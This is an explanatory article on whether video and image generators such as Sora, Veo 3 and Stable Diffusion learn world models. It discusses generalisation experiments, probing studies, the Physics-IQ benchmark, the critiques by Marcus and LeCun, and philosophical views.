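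| Weights | Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Even the set of six included every pair of object types, so the training videos covered all the two-way interactions. Evidently, these pairs alone weren't enough for the models to generalize to most larger scenes. Kang and colleagues conclude that variety of combinations matters more than the number of videos. Each combination added 100,000 videos, so the design doesn't fully separate the two, but the flat scores on familiar combinations suggest that quantity was not the main limit.

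Defenders of video models can accept all of this and still object to the comparison. A ball outside the range is a new kind of event for a network trained only on a few moving shapes. A commercial model is trained on much more varied motion, so far fewer everyday events fall outside its range. If most practical cases are new combinations of familiar parts, a model that recombines well might be useful without having learned any physical laws. It would predict well, but it would not be a general model in Kang and colleagues' sense.

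Kang and colleagues infer what a model has learned from its predictions alone, because they regard its internal knowledge as inaccessible. Esmati and colleagues later probed three large pretrained video models on the same simulated curved paths. Linear readouts recovered the ball's starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 in all three models. For starting velocity, the R² was 0.88 in the 1.3-billion-weight version of Wan and at least 0.99 in the other two.

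These scores are consistent with the failure to extrapolate. The probed model receives a video in which the starting velocity is visible, so reading the velocity from the activations shows that the network keeps track of it, but doesn't show what rule the network applies next. The studies also used different networks. Esmati and colleagues caution that linear probes "do not imply that the model explicitly represents physical laws".

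### Physics-IQ and unusual real events

Simulated balls differ greatly from the videos that commercial models learn from, so Motamed and colleagues filmed real events for a benchmark called Physics-IQ. In one, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of falling dominoes interrupts the chain. In others, a kettlebell or a sheet of paper drops onto a pillow. They filmed 66 scenarios from three angles, twice each, producing 396 eight-second videos. The models receive either up to the first three seconds or only the last frame of that segment, and generate the remaining five seconds.

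Most of the models also receive a written description of the opening, which the researchers worded so that it doesn't reveal the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* describes the problem this addresses. If a prompt says that an apple falls, a falling apple may only show that the model followed the prompt.

The score compares where, when and how much the picture changes in the generated and real videos, and compares their pixels directly. Suppose the falling dominoes change 1,000 pixels in the real video before the duck stops them. In the generated video the whole row falls, changing those same 1,000 pixels and 1,000 others. The overlap score for location is then 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. Motamed and colleagues combine four such measures and scale the result so that two real recordings of the same event score 100%.

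The tests of physical understanding covered six model families, including Sora, Runway Gen 3 and Stable Video Diffusion. The best model scored 29.5%, and the scores were unrelated to how realistic the videos looked. Motamed and colleagues call the models' understanding "severely limited", but add that some scenarios were already solved and that models may be able to learn some physical principles from observation alone.

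A low score can also have other causes. The measures assume a fixed camera, so a model that lets the camera drift loses points even if every domino falls correctly. A model can also lose points for a plausible outcome that differs from the recorded one. Using two recordings to set the 100% mark allows for ordinary variation in friction and timing, but a single opening frame may not show other things that affect the outcome, such as how fast an object was moving. These effects can't easily explain the gap between 29.5% and 100%, but the percentage is not the share of physics that a model has learned.

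### Later video models

Physics-IQ tested models available by January 2025, and its scores should not be applied to the generators of late 2026. Three of its researchers, Swersky, Jaini and Geirhos, also co-wrote a much more optimistic paper later that year, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). It studied what Google's Veo 3 can do from instructions alone, without training for the task. Esmati and colleagues cite it for signs of compositional reasoning and an understanding of interactions. Gabeur and colleagues cite it among earlier work in which generators drew rough depth maps and object outlines on request.

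These abilities are evidence against the idea that video models can only replay familiar clips. They are weaker evidence of an action model, since a correct video of one task doesn't show that the model would respond correctly to a different action from the same starting point. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Veo 3 generated a video of a basketball bouncing downstairs as gravity would make it and deforming on impact. But on the paper's benchmark, leading video models did much better on visual quality than on reasoning.

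In June 2026, the survey *World Models* (2026) still concluded that video generators capture regularities associated with physical behaviour but "do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints". This standard is very demanding, because nothing in an ordinary trained network guarantees that its output will obey a law. A model could pass every test of extrapolation and still not "enforce" anything. The survey's more useful question is whether a system can ever learn how the world works by passively watching video, or whether it has to act on the world.

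Motamed and colleagues describe the argument that acting on the world helps a learner work out cause and effect. A child can push a toy and see what changes, while a video model is trained only on recordings of events that happen together and has to infer which causes which. Videos of people pushing things provide some evidence about the effects of actions, but the model doesn't control those actions, and people seldom film the comparison case in which nobody pushes.

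### Marcus and LeCun on pixels

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, argues in *No, Sora has not “learned physics”* that the laws of physics "are about objects, not pixels", whereas Sora has only pixels and image spaces to work with. He attributes the four-legged ants and three-armed people in Sora's videos to the lack of an underlying model of their bodies.

The research on scene maps contradicts part of this argument. Open image generators have internal quantities that follow objects, and changing them can move an object across the picture. Sora's weights are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it has them too, but there is no reason to assume that training on pixels prevents it. The rest of the argument still holds, because a network can track a ball as an object and still apply the wrong rule to its motion. Extra limbs also fit the patch theory.

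Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to generating pixels at all. In a public post about Sora in February 2024, he argued that a generator only has to produce one of a vast number of plausible videos, which is much easier than predicting how a particular real scene will continue after a particular action. He added that predicting every visible detail is pointless, because most details don't matter for deciding what to do. Someone trying to catch a falling glass needs to predict where it will fall, but not the pattern of reflections on its side.

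LeCun's alternative is to predict abstract descriptions. *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators and world models for robots, describes his V-JEPA as learning abstract representations of videos by predicting missing parts. LeCun uses "world model" to mean an action model that is useful for planning, so a still-image generator would not meet his standard even with a perfect depth map.

Probes for physical plausibility did better on Wan than on V-JEPA 2, and in a separate study a small readout reconstructed scenes more accurately from Wan than from V-JEPA. These comparisons of activations don't support the view that generators learn less about the world. Latent diffusion models also work on compressed pictures, so they already ignore some detail, though they keep enough to rebuild the image. But none of this addresses LeCun's main point, because the probes don't measure whether either kind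 of model helps an agent choose an action. Physics-IQ comes somewhat closer to his standard because it requires models to continue one real scene, but it doesn't involve choosing an action either.

Some video models do take actions as input. Kang and colleagues mention models for self-driving cars that receive the driver's operations, models for robots that receive control signals, and Genie, which infers actions from unlabeled recordings of video games. Experiments can test whether the scenes these models predict change correctly with the action.

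### Philosophical treatments

Philosophers have written mostly about video generators such as Sora, and seldom about still images. In his 2024 essay *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?*, Raphaël Millière distinguishes running a simulation from representing properties of a scene. A game's physics engine stores a glass as an object with a position and a mass, and updates its state moment by moment. A generator might represent depth and shape in its activations without running such a simulation. On this distinction, Chen and colleagues' results are relevant to representation, while a claim that a generator simulates the world needs evidence about how its internal states change.

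*What Are Lacking in Sora and V-JEPA's World Models?* uses Kant's theory of the imagination to define what a coherent world model requires, and finds both systems incomplete. LeCun's alternative, V-JEPA, is therefore as open to criticism as the generators he rejects. The paper's standard is also higher than that of any of the experiments, because it requires understanding the world as well as predicting it correctly.

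*The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) goes further and adopts Heidegger's description of machines as "world-less". In this tradition, a world is something in which things matter to someone, and nothing a trained network computes matters to it. Shakeri offers this as an interpretation of machine learning, not as a prediction about what networks can do. Depth probes and physics tests couldn't settle it, because on this view a network could pass them all and still nothing would matter to it.

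### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The table lists evidence that would help to decide whether a particular generator has each kind of world model.

| Meaning | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Scene map | Changing the internal depth moves objects nearer or farther as predicted, and equally large random changes don't | Removing the supposed map leaves the layout intact |
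| Action model | Different actions from the same starting point lead to the right outcomes, even when the prompt doesn't describe them | The outcome follows the wording of the prompt, whatever the starting point |
| General model | Accuracy holds for speeds, sizes and combinations outside the training data | Errors jump outside the range, and outputs drift towards familiar cases |

There is fairly good evidence that Stable Diffusion v1.4 has a scene map for object position, and partial evidence that it has one for depth. Some systems qualify as action models, but a generator that only turns captions into still pictures does not. The clearest evidence against a general model comes from Kang and colleagues' small transformers. Large video models are hard to test because their makers seldom disclose the training data, so outsiders can't tell which events are new to the model.

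So Chen and colleagues' dispute with someone who says that an image generator has no dynamics is mostly verbal. Both can agree on every result and differ only on whether a representation of a scene without dynamics counts as a world model. Shakeri's disagreement with the engineers is also about the meaning of "world". The dispute between OpenAI and Marcus is largely empirical, since they make different predictions about how video models will handle unfamiliar events as they grow. LeCun's objection is partly verbal and partly empirical. He uses a stricter definition, but he also predicts that generating pixels is a poor route to systems that can plan, which could turn out to be wrong.

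An experiment could test whether a video model uses its scene map to work out motion. Researchers could have the model generate a ball rolling sideways and, early in the run, change only its internal representation of the ball's depth. With an ideal camera, a ball moved to twice the distance but rolling at the same actual speed should look half as wide and cross the picture half as fast. If the ball shrank but kept its old speed across the frame, the network would be using depth to draw the ball but not to work out its motion.
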